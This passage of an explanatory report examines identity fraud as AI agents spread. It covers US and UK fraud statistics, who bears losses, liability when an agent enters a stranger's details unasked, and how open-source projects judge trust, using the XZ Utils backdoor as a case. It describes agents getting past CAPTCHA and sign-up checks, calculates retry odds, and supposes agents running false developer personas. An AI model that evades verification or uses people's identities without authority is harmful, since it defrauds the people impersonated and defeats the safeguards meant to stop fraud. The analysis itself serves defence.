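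An AI agent can get past a CAPTCHA with help from any person who can solve it, but a helper who takes a face check would need to look like the portrait on each document. A bank that searches for repeated faces may also recognise a helper who shows their own face under many names. Checks that tie an application to one particular person are therefore more useful against assisted fraud than checks that only require a human.

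The agent's chance of success also depends on how many retries it is allowed. If it gets three independent attempts at the weak step, its chance of passing that step rises from 5% to about 14%, and its chance of completing the whole fraud from 3% to about 9%. Even a 3% chance may be profitable if attempts cost almost nothing and nobody links them to each other.

An AI agent could plausibly already commit identity fraud alone at services that ask only for contact details and a CAPTCHA, since Mythos 5 got through such a sign-up on a live site. The evidence does not show an agent doing the same at a bank that checks a document and a live face. The more likely offender at such a bank is a person who has an agent handle the research, forms and messages, and does what the agent can't. Tests of agents working alone will underestimate what that person can achieve. But investigators would have a person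 to look for, who may be easier to find if they used their own face or bank account.

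## How often does it happen, and who bears the loss?

When a bank discovers a false application in Ana's name, it can rarely tell whether a person, a script (a program that repeats fixed steps) or an AI agent filled it in. Ana knows even less, because she has only a bill for something she never bought.

A bank would usually need records from the company that ran the model to determine reliably whether an AI agent committed the fraud, and it has no routine way to get them. The official counts of identity fraud in the United States and the United Kingdom therefore don't separate fraud by AI agents from other identity fraud.

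### What the official counts measure

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 31,675 identity theft complaints. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts the losses at more than $185 million and the previous year's complaints at 21,403, so complaints rose by 48%.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 1,358,253 reports of identity theft in the same year, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. That is 43 times the FBI's number. The FTC's database stores what consumers report, according to the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). It draws on nearly 180 sources, including the agency's own website, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, which also quotes an FTC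 official who considers reported fraud losses a fraction of the real ones. The $15.9 billion in that title covers fraud in general, so dividing it by the number of identity thefts would not give the average loss per theft.

British figures come mostly from companies rather than from victims. Cifas, a fraud prevention service, collects cases from nearly 800 member organisations, including banks, shops, insurers and phone companies. UK Finance, which represents the banking industry, collects figures on its members' losses.

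Suppose an impostor applies for three credit cards in Ana's name, gets two of them and spends money on one. The FBI would record one complaint, but only if Ana filed it. Cifas could receive three cases if all three card companies were members. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) would count one case, because it leaves out attempts that cost nobody any money. If the impostor spent money on both cards, it would count two cases for the same victim.

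The latest figures from Cifas are in Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), published in August.

| Source | Period | What one unit is | Number |
|---|---|---|---:|
| FBI | 2025 | A complaint of identity theft | 31,675 |
| FTC, as reported by Experian | 2025 | A consumer's report of identity theft | 1,358,253 |
| Cifas | January–June 2026 | An identity fraud case filed by a member | nearly 130,000 |
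| UK Finance | 2025 | A card account opened in someone else's name, with a loss | 21,141 |
| UK Finance | 2025 | A card account taken over, with a loss | 82,030 |

The average loss was about £760 on a card account opened in someone else's name (£16.1 million ÷ 21,141) and about £460 on a card account that was taken over. When criminals got into bank accounts online, through an app or by phone, they took about £2,770 per case. UK Finance records more card account takeovers than card accounts opened in someone else's name, but Cifas records more than three identity frauds for every account takeover. Their figures can both be right because they cover different industries and count different events.

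UK trends don't suggest that AI has caused a large rise in successful fraud. UK Finance counted 13% fewer card accounts opened in other people's names in 2025 than in 2024, and 10% fewer takeovers of card accounts. Combined losses from the two have fallen by 32% since 2023, while AI models became much more capable. Identity fraud cases at Cifas fell by 3% in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*, and then rose by 9% in the first half of 2026. Better defences may have hidden a large increase in attempts.

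Fraud losses in UK telephone banking more than halved in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest UK Finance has ever reported. UK Finance partly credits voice recognition software, which did badly against clones in the laboratory tests, but also notes that fewer customers use telephone banking. That decline in use could explain much of the fall, so the figure is poor evidence that the software works. The fall is still rough evidence against a wave of successful voice clones at British banks.

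Losses from unauthorised online, app and telephone banking rose by 15% to £56.2 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose by 38%, according to *UK Finance*, an article by The Paypers on the industry's half-year report.

Synthetic identities are harder to count because no real owner exists to complain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that Cifas members filed 35% fewer "false identity" cases in the first half of 2026, while Cifas warned of growing concern about synthetic identities. Either fraudsters are using fewer of them or companies are discovering fewer.

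When people let someone else use their account, as Luis did, Cifas records it as misuse by the genuine account holder. Cases linked to "money muling" (moving criminals' money through one's own account) rose by 69% to more than 13,000, and 57% involved people under 30. If face checks are making stolen identities harder to use, criminals have more reason to recruit people who can pass the checks, but the figures don't show whether this is why muling rose.

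The FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of this to investment scams, which leaves $261 million for all other crimes. The count misses victims who never suspected AI and includes any who wrongly blamed it. The FBI has said the figures may be too low.

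### How to read a vendor's percentage

Companies that sell fraud protection publish much more dramatic numbers. In Biometric Update's *From verifying humans to AI agents*, the identity verification company Socure claims that AI-driven fraud attacks across its network increased by more than 8,000% in 2025. It doesn't give a starting number or define an AI-driven attack.

An increase of 8,000% multiplies a number by 81. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 fraud attempts in one year, and its software labels 1,000 of them AI-driven:

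AI-driven attempts the next year = 1,000 × 81 = 81,000

If the total stays at 1,000,000, the other attempts have fallen from 999,000 to 919,000. An increase of 8,000% could therefore happen without any increase in fraud, if criminals used AI for work they had previously done by hand. The software may also have become better at recognising AI. Socure's figure is reasonable evidence that its customers see more AI than before, but it doesn't measure how much more fraud they face.

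In *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026), TransUnion, which sells fraud protection, reported that the overall rate of suspected digital fraud it measured fell to 3.8% in 2025. It argues that fraudsters have moved from easily detected attacks to more sophisticated ones. That may be true, but a falling rate could also mean less fraud, so the argument needs separate evidence.

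TransUnion also estimated that US lenders had $2.4 billion of exposure to synthetic identities at the end of June 2026, including $1.5 billion in car loans. Help Net Security points out that this is the amount lenders could lose. If borrowers failed to repay a quarter of it, the loss would be $600 million. The estimate also can't be compared with losses over a year, such as the FBI's $185 million, because it can include loans made in earlier years.

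TransUnion found that 81% of suspected digital fraud occurred at logins and financial transactions, but that share can fall even as the number of frauds rises. Suppose a company has 810 suspected frauds at those points and 190 elsewhere, mostly at sign-up. If more sign-up fraud raises the 190 to 380 the next year and nothing else changes, the share falls to 68% although the company has 190 more suspected frauds. The 81% is useful for deciding where to look, but a bank should still count its own cases before it moves staff away from checking new applicants.

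### Students who never enrolled

Student aid attracts impostors because a college may check applicants less strictly than a bank does, and part of the money can go to the student for living costs. The applications in Haque's name could have released $50,000 in student loans, which is a potential loss, like TransUnion's exposure.

Official estimates of losses are small relative to the number of fraudulent applications. In June 2025 the US Department of Education said it had found about $90 million in aid paid to ineligible recipients, including more than $30 million paid in the names of dead people. The Associated Press analysed fraud reports from California's community colleges and counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected false enrolments. The colleges could not recover at least $11.1 million.

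The unrecovered money comes to about $50 for each suspected enrolment, so most of these enrolments probably earned the impostor nothing. A person filling in forms by hand would struggle to make a living at that rate, but software could make it worthwhile. That is an economic reason to expect agents in student-aid fraud, though neither total shows whether agents were involved.

A fake student can also take a place in a full class that a real student needs to graduate, and teachers have to work out which of their students are real.

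The department responded in June 2025 with a temporary rule for the summer term. Colleges had to check a government-issued photo ID for about 125,000 selected first-time applicants, either in person or on a live video call. The department promised more permanent screening for the autumn. A document check should stop many impostors who have only a name and a social security number, and a check against death records should stop those who use dead people's names. A video call is less reliable, for the same reasons as at banks, and college staff usually have less training than bank staff.

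By December 2025 the department claimed to have prevented more than $1 billion in student-aid fraud that year. That estimate depends on how much each blocked applicant would have received. If California is a guide, many would have received nothing, so the $1 billion is not a measure of what fraudsters had previously been collecting.

### Employees under stolen names

North Korean workers have used other people's identities to earn wages. A worker applies for a remote job under a real American's name and, once hired, controls a company computer from abroad while a helper keeps it in the United States. The background check examines the American, so it finds a real person with a real history.

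In July 2025 a federal court sentenced an Arizona woman who had pleaded guilty to helping such workers. According to the Justice Department, her case involved 68 stolen identities, 309 US companies and more than $17 million. That is an average of four or five companies per identity, so a new hire's other full-time jobs would have been a warning sign to an employer that knew about them.

Two more US residents were sentenced in April 2026. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks' Newest Insider Threat* (2026) reports that their operations used the identities of more than 80 Americans, placed workers in more than 100 US companies and earned more than $5 million for the North Korean government.

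The companies received some work for these wages, so the sums are not quite losses. The larger risk is what a worker can access from inside the company. PYMNTS points out that a false employee at a bank could study its fraud detection models and internal controls for months without setting off an alert. The sanctioned government gets the wages, and the American whose name the worker used may receive a tax demand for income they never earned. In the Arizona case, the Justice Department said the tax and social security authorities had received false wage reports under the victims' names.

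Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described how North Korean workers used Claude to invent backgrounds, write messages, pass coding tests and write the code their jobs required. Anthropic concluded that many could not do basic technical work without it. North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers, and Anthropic argued that AI removed this limit. This is better evidence than most accounts of AI fraud because Anthropic could see the requests directly, but it covers only workers who used Claude.

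In these cases, people used AI as a tool. PYMNTS says generative AI has cut the cost of building a false employee's identity to nearly zero. That may be true of a résumé or a portrait, but the schemes still needed helpers in the United States, and it was these helpers whom the courts sentenced. An agent could plausibly do much more of the daily work than a 2025 chatbot, but it would still need someone to receive the computer and the pay.

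### Who pays

The division of losses depends on what the impostor did and, in some cases, on which country the victim lives in.

| What happened | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor borrows in Ana's name | The lender, once it accepts that she did not borrow | The lender, on the same condition |
| An impostor empties her account | Mostly the bank, if she reports it in time | The bank, in nearly all cases |
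| Someone deceives her into sending the money | Usually Ana | Ana's bank and the recipient's bank, up to £85,000 |

Ana does not owe a debt that somebody else took on in her name, but it is hard to convince the lender of this when its records show that she applied and passed its checks. Until she does, debt collectors may call her and her credit record may suffer. The Department of Education can cancel a federal student loan that resulted from identity theft, but taxpayers then bear the loss if the college doesn't return the money.

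When an impostor takes money from an American consumer's account electronically, federal law limits the consumer's loss. If Ana's card or login is stolen and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. After that she can lose up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she may also bear later losses that a prompt report would have prevented. Criminals in the FBI's account takeover cases often wired the money out, and wire transfers mostly fall under other rules. Those rules can leave the customer with the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on.

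British victims of unauthorised payments have similar legal protection, and banks refund them fully in more than 98% of cases, according to UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025).

The countries' rules differ most when the customer makes the payment. Suppose a caller pretends to work for Ana's bank. If she reads out a code and the caller uses it to take $5,000, US law treats the transfer as unauthorised, because the caller obtained the code by fraud. If the caller persuades her to send the $5,000 herself, she authorised it, and no general federal rule requires the bank to refund her.

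In the United Kingdom, banks have had to reimburse most such payments since October 2024, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and banks may deduct up to £100, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) (APP stands for "authorised push payment", one the customer sends). The rule covers consumers, very small businesses and charities, but not payments to foreign accounts.

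The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), the UK authority responsible for the rule, reports that in the first 18 months victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims eligible for reimbursement. Consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible. UK Finance, which also counts foreign payments and larger businesses, found that victims got back £354.3 million of the £576.4 million they lost in 2025, or 61%. The share rose to 65% in the first half of 2026.

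One objection to reimbursement is that people will take less care if they expect a refund. The regulator sees no sign of this and notes that banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. But that percentage depends partly on how strictly banks judge their customers, so it doesn't prove that people are as careful as before.

UK Finance objects that banks pay for frauds that start elsewhere. It found that 66% of these cases in 2025 began online and 17% through telecoms, and it wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute. UK Finance represents the companies that currently pay, but its argument has merit, because a platform that carries a false advertisement can remove it before any payment reaches a bank. Banks still have the last chance to stop the payment, which is a good reason for them to keep paying some of the cost.

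These categories don't fit AI assistants well. If Ana gives an assistant her login and it pays $800 instead of $80, a US bank may reply that she supplied the means of access. When a customer gives someone a card or code, federal rules generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The rule refers to a person, and it is unclear how courts would apply it to software. The British reimbursement rule might not help Ana either, because nobody deceived her.

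### What an impersonated person can do

Americans can ask each of the three national credit bureaus for a free credit freeze, which stops most new lenders from seeing their credit file. Few lenders will lend without seeing the file, so a freeze blocks many false applications even when every detail on the form is correct. The person who requested the freeze must lift it before applying for credit. A fraud alert is a milder measure that leaves the file open but prompts lenders to take extra steps to confirm the applicant's identity.

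A credit freeze does not protect an account that already exists. It probably would not have protected Haque either, since most federal loans to undergraduates involve no credit check. Banks may also open ordinary accounts without checking a credit file, although some use a specialist bureau that also accepts freezes.

Someone who discovers a false debt should tell the lender at once, dispute the debt in writing and report the theft to the FTC, whose website produces an identity theft report. A victim who sends a credit bureau that report and proof of identity can require it to block the false entries, normally within four business days. A police report can help if a lender is sceptical. In the United Kingdom, a victim can dispute the debt with the lender and the credit reference agencies, and can pay Cifas to put a warning on their name so that its members check applications more carefully.

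All of this takes time, and the victim must also prove their identity to the organisations that mistook an impostor for them, as Alvarado had to at his college. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US charity, gives free advice by phone, text and online chat. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026), based on 6,188 people who contacted the charity, describes identity crimes as increasingly "multi-layered", so closing one false account may not be enough. People who contact a helpline probably have worse problems than average, but it is still worth checking for other false accounts.

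Victims can suffer severe harm even when the lender bears the whole financial loss. In a survey for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Consumer Impact Report*, about a quarter of general consumers who had been victims of identity crime said they had seriously considered self-harm.

### When nobody intended the fraud

Suppose a man asks an agent to register him for a trade fair and goes to bed. The form requires a second contact person, so the agent enters Ana's details, which it finds in his old email. The organiser later sends Ana a bill for $9,000.

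A prosecutor would have trouble finding an offender. US federal law punishes someone who "knowingly" uses another person's identifying details without lawful authority in connection with another offence. The Supreme Court held in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) that aggravated identity theft, which adds two years in prison, requires the defendant to have known the details belonged to a real person. In England and Wales, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. The man knew nothing about Ana's details. The agent entered them, but it can't be a defendant because it is not a legal person.

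The man's position would change if the agent had done this before and he had deliberately avoided looking at what it submitted. US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed the fact was very likely and took steps not to learn it. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. If nobody had guilty knowledge, Ana is left with a civil claim, which can succeed on negligence alone.

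She might bring her claim against the operator, the person or company that gave the agent its task. The man chose to use an agent, stood to benefit from it and gave it access to his email. Contract law in most US states already allows an "electronic agent" to bind the person using it even if no human reviewed the deal, so it would be odd if he could keep the benefits without answering for the harm. But he may have had no idea that the agent could do such a thing and no practical way to test it. If courts hold ordinary users responsible for everything unexpected their agents do, careful people may stop using agents while careless ones continue. He may also be unable to pay.

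The deployer, which builds the model into a product and supplies it, has more control. It decides which tools the agent can use, what the agent records and when the agent must ask for permission. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer about fares, rejecting its attempt to blame its website's chatbot. But the passenger who received that answer was the airline's customer, whereas Ana has no relationship with the company that supplied the man's agent. A deployer may also have bought access to a model whose training it can't inspect or change.

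The developer trains the model and can reduce the behaviour in every product that uses it. It has had some warning, because Anthropic has published how Mythos 5 got around a sign-up requirement. A large developer can also spread the cost of compensation over millions of customers. But the developer doesn't know about the man's task or Ana's details, and it can't supervise a model that others have downloaded and altered. A developer liable for every altered copy might stop releasing models openly.

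Product liability law may not help Ana much. The European Union's new directive covers software placed on the market from December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a false debt by itself. Many US courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses in defective-product claims.

American courts sometimes assess negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

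B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Suppose one registration in 20,000 ends with the agent using a stranger's details, at an average cost of $9,000:

P × L = 9,000 ÷ 20,000 = $0.45

If the agent showed the user the finished form before sending it, checking it might take the user ten seconds, worth about $0.06 at $20 an hour. Even if users noticed only half of the errors, that $0.06 check would prevent $0.23 of harm. A deployer that left out the check would have a weak defence, as would a user who clicked past the warning, and a court could divide the loss between them.

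The calculation favours putting most of the duty on whoever can add the check cheaply, usually the deployer. If the man built the agent himself from a downloaded model, it would be him. But before Ana can sue, she has to find out that an agent was involved and who ran it. She needs a record that links the agent to its operator, and the organiser's records may show only her name.

If the agent had invented the contact person, there would be no real Ana to complain, and the offence of using another person's details would not normally apply. The organiser could still claim its $9,000 from the man or the agent's supplier. An open-source project deceived by an invented developer might have lost only its maintainers' time, and it would be hard to claim compensation for that.

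## How do open-source projects decide whom to trust?

Most open-source projects judge newcomers by the code they send and how they behave, and never ask who they are. A project that gives an invented developer the right to release its code risks far more than wasted time. Banks try to prevent the equivalent mistake by finding out who an applicant is.

### From a first change to the release keys

Suppose Ana finds a bug in a program she uses. She opens a GitHub account, fixes the code and submits a pull request. After automated tests run, a maintainer reads the change, perhaps asks for improvements, and then merges it without anyone having asked Ana for proof of identity.

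After a contributor has made several good changes, the maintainers know her name and may ask her to sort bug reports. Later they may give her commit access, the right to change the code directly. A few contributors become maintainers and receive the keys or passwords for publishing new versions. Some large projects vote on each promotion, while the owner of a small one may decide alone.

Projects have good reasons to check work and reputation instead of legal identity. A maintainer can test a correction without knowing the contributor's real name. Some contributors would be in danger if a government or an abusive former partner could connect them with their work. Projects also accept help from all over the world, and a volunteer in Finland can't easily judge an identity card from Bolivia or store a copy of it safely.

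Reputation used to be hard to fake because contributing took effort. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how newcomers once had to join a mailing list, learn a project's customs and explain why their change mattered. These requirements kept out some capable people, but they showed that those who persisted were interested in the project. AI can now produce a pull request in seconds, but a maintainer takes as long as before to review it.

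A record of accepted changes is also valuable outside the project, because recruiters look at it. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, a maintainer's complaint (Neil, 2026), describes how someone can ask an AI model to pick projects, find problems in them and submit fixes. The person then appears to care about software they have never used.

AI agents' work is now common in such records. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese article on GitHub's annual report, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. In September, projects merged 90% of the agent-drafted pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. These figures seem to include companies' private projects, where colleagues approve each other's work, so they don't show how often a stranger's change is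 accepted. But they suggest that a list of merged changes is weak evidence of a human's skill or effort.

### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code records.

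Jia Tan kept sending useful changes, and Collin accepted them. In April 2022, after Collin had accepted four, an account called Jigar Kumar complained that another had been waiting too long. Over the next two months, Kumar and another account, Dennis Ens, pressed Collin to hand over the project. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens expressed sympathy and again suggested finding a new maintainer.

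Cox notes that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, and thinks someone probably created them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. CyberScoop also describes the emails as a pressure campaign, apparently with the same goal. Nobody has publicly proved who ran the accounts, but a single actor or group running them all would fit the evidence well.

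By the end of December 2022, 14 months after the first, harmless change, Jia Tan had commit access. As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). The first release under Jia Tan's control came out in March 2023. The attack began in February 2024, more than two years after the first change.

Jia Tan hid malicious code in binary test files, which a reviewer can't read like ordinary source code. An altered build script then added the code to the finished software. The script was in the release archive that Linux distributions download, but not in the public code repository. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, a widely used remote login program, without logging in.

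Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He warned Debian and other Linux distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day. The code had already reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

### What an agent would make cheaper

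No public evidence ties the XZ attack to AI. The pressure emails date from the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

An agent could now do much of the work of running a false developer identity, such as finding bugs, writing small fixes, answering emails and keeping several invented characters consistent. Suppose one false developer takes a person five hours a week for two years, or 520 hours. If an agent did most of the work and the person supervised it for half an hour a week, the same developer would take 52 hours. The person could then run ten false developers in the time one used to take, and would succeed if a single exhausted maintainer gave in to any of them.

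An agent can't make a cautious maintainer grant commit access sooner, but it can wait in many projects at once. It may also build an early reputation quickly, since the security company Socket has described an agent that got changes accepted within days. Designing a backdoor that survives expert scrutiny is harder. Even the XZ attackers made mistakes, and testing software reported errors at the backdoor's entry point nine days after its release.

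### What each control proves

Projects have several ways to check a contributor or a change, and most of them establish less than their names suggest.

| Control | What it shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Author name on a commit | What somebody typed | Who wrote the code |
| Signed commit | Control of a particular key | Who holds the key and what they intend |
| Two-factor login | Control of a password and a second proof | Who opened the account |
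| In-person key signing | That a member met the key's holder and accepted their identity | Whether the holder is honest |
| Sign-off statement | That somebody claimed the right to submit the code | Whether the claim is true |
| Vouching | That a trusted member accepted the person | How well the member knows them |
| Trusted publishing | That a release came through an approved automated process | Whether the code is safe |
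| Two approvals | That two accounts approved the change | Whether two people did |

Git, the program most projects use to record changes, stores whatever author name and email address the user has entered. Among Jia Tan's commits, one gives the author only as "jiat75", one has a different email address, and one uses the name Jia Cheong Tan.

Git also records who added a change to the code, who may not be its author, and the time zone set on their computer. After the attack, people searched these records for clues to Jia Tan's location. Some commits that Jia Tan had added showed a time zone two hours ahead of universal time, but Colomar (2024) found that they named Collin as the author and concluded that the clue was misleading. Jia Tan's own actions consistently showed a zone eight hours ahead, but anyone can change a computer's time zone.

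A signed commit is much harder to forge. Ana's computer signs the code with a private key, much as her phone signs the bank's challenge when she uses a passkey. However, an invented developer can create a key too, so if Jia Tan signed a malicious release, the signature would still correctly identify Jia Tan as the signer.

Signatures are more useful against intruders. The *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the central part of the operating system), explains that after someone broke into core kernel.org systems in 2011, the administrators decided to assume that any part of the infrastructure could be compromised. They tell people to trust developers' keys and never the servers that host the code. An intruder who alters code on a server can't sign it as a developer without that developer's key.

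Two-factor login likewise protects honest contributors from account takeover, and in 2023 GitHub began requiring it from people who contribute code. But it doesn't stop someone who opened an account under a false name. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases in both the XZ attack and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages, came from accounts that projects already trusted.

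### Meeting in person and signing for the code

Debian checks identity more strictly than most projects. A prospective developer needs existing members to sign their key, usually after meeting them and looking at an identity document. This makes it much harder to invent a developer, because somebody has to turn up in person. But some members check more carefully than others. At a Debian conference in 2006, the developer Martin Krafft presented an identity card that no state had issued, and many people accepted it.

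A sign-off is a line of text in which a contributor gives a name and certifies their right to submit the code. The Linux kernel project introduced the statement that contributors certify, the Developer Certificate of Origin, in 2004. A sign-off helps if someone later disputes who owned the code, but contributors don't have to prove their identity to add one. Kernel contributors used to have to sign with a real name. Since 2023 they have had to use a "known identity", which can be an established pseudonym.

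### Asking members to vouch

Vouching formalises something maintainers already do when they ask a colleague about a newcomer. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the Ghostty terminal, released a system called Vouch. He explained that people can't contribute to a project until someone vouches for them (quoted in Willison 2026, *Vouch*). Contributors can vouch for newcomers in a comment or denounce people they want to block, and each project decides who may do this and on what grounds.

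Vouch keeps its decisions in a simple file. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists, so a person whom one project trusts doesn't have to start again at the next. This is convenient for honest contributors, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2% chance of vouching for a particular impostor, and each accepts anyone on the others' lists:

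Chance that at least one accepts the impostor = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

That one mistake would let the impostor into all ten projects. A project can reduce the risk by requiring vouches from two or more projects, or by using another project's list only to decide whose changes to review first. Vouching would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, since Collin would have had good reason to vouch for a helpful contributor.

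### Publishing without a stored password

A maintainer traditionally publishes new versions using a password or access token that may remain valid for years. Anyone who steals it can publish in the maintainer's name.

Trusted publishing removes that long-lived secret. The maintainer first tells the package registry, the service that distributes the software, which automated process may publish it. When that process runs, the code hosting service confirms the process's identity to the registry, which then issues a credential that soon expires. LWN (2026), a news site covering Linux and free software, reports that this protects against the theft of long-lived credentials but is no "silver bullet".

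It does little against a dishonest maintainer, who can put malicious code into the repository and let the approved process publish it. It might still have made the XZ attack harder to hide. If an automated process had built the release from the public repository alone, Jia Tan would have had to put the altered script there, where others could see it. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor to other distributions.

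### Two reviewers, or one person twice

Suppose a project requires two people other than the author to approve every change, and each reviewer overlooks a well-hidden malicious change 30% of the time. If the reviewers are independent:

Chance that both overlook it = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%

If one attacker holds both reviewing accounts, a malicious change has a 100% chance of passing review, even though the project's records still show two approvals. If the attacker holds only one, the chance is 30%, because only the honest reviewer is really checking the change.

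Even a small share of attackers with two accounts can undo much of the benefit. If they hold both accounts in one attempt out of ten:

Malicious changes that pass = (0.9 × 0.09) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.18, or 18%

More than half of those changes would come from the one case in ten.

Two honest reviewers can also miss the same malicious changes. If 20% of these changes are in files that neither reviewer can read, such as XZ's binary test files, and each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest, then each misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). About 21% get past both reviewers (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²), compared with 9% if all their misses were independent. A third reviewer would barely help, but refusing unexplained binary files might help a lot.

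The XZ case shows why separate names are weak evidence of separate people. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen submitted two changes that later helped the backdoor work. Collin revised the final version and Jia Tan merged it. Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the malicious release, and Cox found no other trace of him online. If one actor controlled both Jansen and Jia Tan, a rule requiring approval from someone other than the author would have let Jia Tan approve Jansen's changes, and Collin would have been the only independent reviewer.

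Many projects don't have two reviewers. Collin and Jia Tan made 96% of all commits to XZ, according to a student blog at the University of Calgary. A strict two-person rule would have stopped work before Jia Tan arrived, and afterwards would have forced Collin to wait for Jia Tan's approval. A small project could instead reserve the rule for releases, build scripts and binary files, and ask an outside organisation to supply the second reviewer. The first reviewer should know the second independently, and not only as an account with a good record.

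### Limiting what strangers can send

GitHub has given maintainers several new controls in 2026, mainly to reduce the number of changes they have to review. Since February, maintainers have been able to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has given special access. Since April, the list of pull requests has shown each contributor's role in the project, according to GitHub (2026).

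In June 2026, GitHub added a limit on how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. An AI agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Later that month, maintainers gained the option to let only collaborators report problems, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). In August, GitHub announced that an organisation could apply one limit to all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

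These limits apply per account, so someone with 20 sock puppet accounts can have 60 pull requests open in a project that allows three. GitHub also acknowledges that a project's own limit doesn't stop someone from submitting changes to hundreds of projects, and says it is looking for ways to detect this.

According to Chiang, maintainers have been able to exempt accounts automatically since 28 October once they reach a certain age or have had enough changes merged. This spares honest regular contributors a delay, but a patient attacker such as Jia Tan could have met both conditions. Chiang argues that such controls reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust, and that projects most need more people to review code and tighter control over permissions. The XZ attack supports that argument, although a maintainer with fewer poor submissions to read may have more time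 to notice a malicious one.

Ladybird, codex and tldraw stopped accepting outside pull requests in 2026, according to codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*. This takes away the usual way for both impostors and honest newcomers to build a reputation. The file transfer tool curl still accepts pull requests, but its maintainers spend no time on one until it has passed 200 automated test jobs. These filter out careless changes without checking who sent them.

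### Rules about AI-assisted code

Most projects with AI policies accept AI-assisted code. Chiang cites a website that had listed the policies of 221 large or widely used projects by 20 November 2026. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others set conditions, such as disclosure or human review.

LWN's *Fedora floats AI-assisted contributions policy* reports that Fedora's draft policy of September 2025 made contributors fully responsible for what they submitted, with or without AI. Under a revised version, contributors should disclose AI assistance except in unusual, justifiable cases. The revision also barred AI from making the final decision on a contribution or on someone's standing in the community, though automated tools could still look for common errors. Fedora's council approved a policy in October 2025.

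Mike McGrath, a Red Hat vice president, objected that the draft banned AI decisions before Fedora had tried them. Jef Spaleta, Fedora's project leader, replied that the project had no workable way for AI systems to earn the same trust as a person. Spaleta's reply seems stronger because, if an agent could approve changes, a contributor who found a way to deceive it might be able to do so repeatedly.

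Spaleta opposed a complete ban on AI tools, arguing that people would use them anyway and stop talking about it. A reader answered that a project can require contributors to affirm they used no AI and punish anyone it catches lying. That may deter people with a reputation to lose, but someone using an invented persona can abandon it and start again.

Projects have found it hard to enforce disclosure of AI use, even among ordinary contributors. The Linux kernel project asked people to add an "Assisted-by" label to AI-assisted changes. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle had the label, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. Some people hadn't read the rule, and others feared a hostile reaction.

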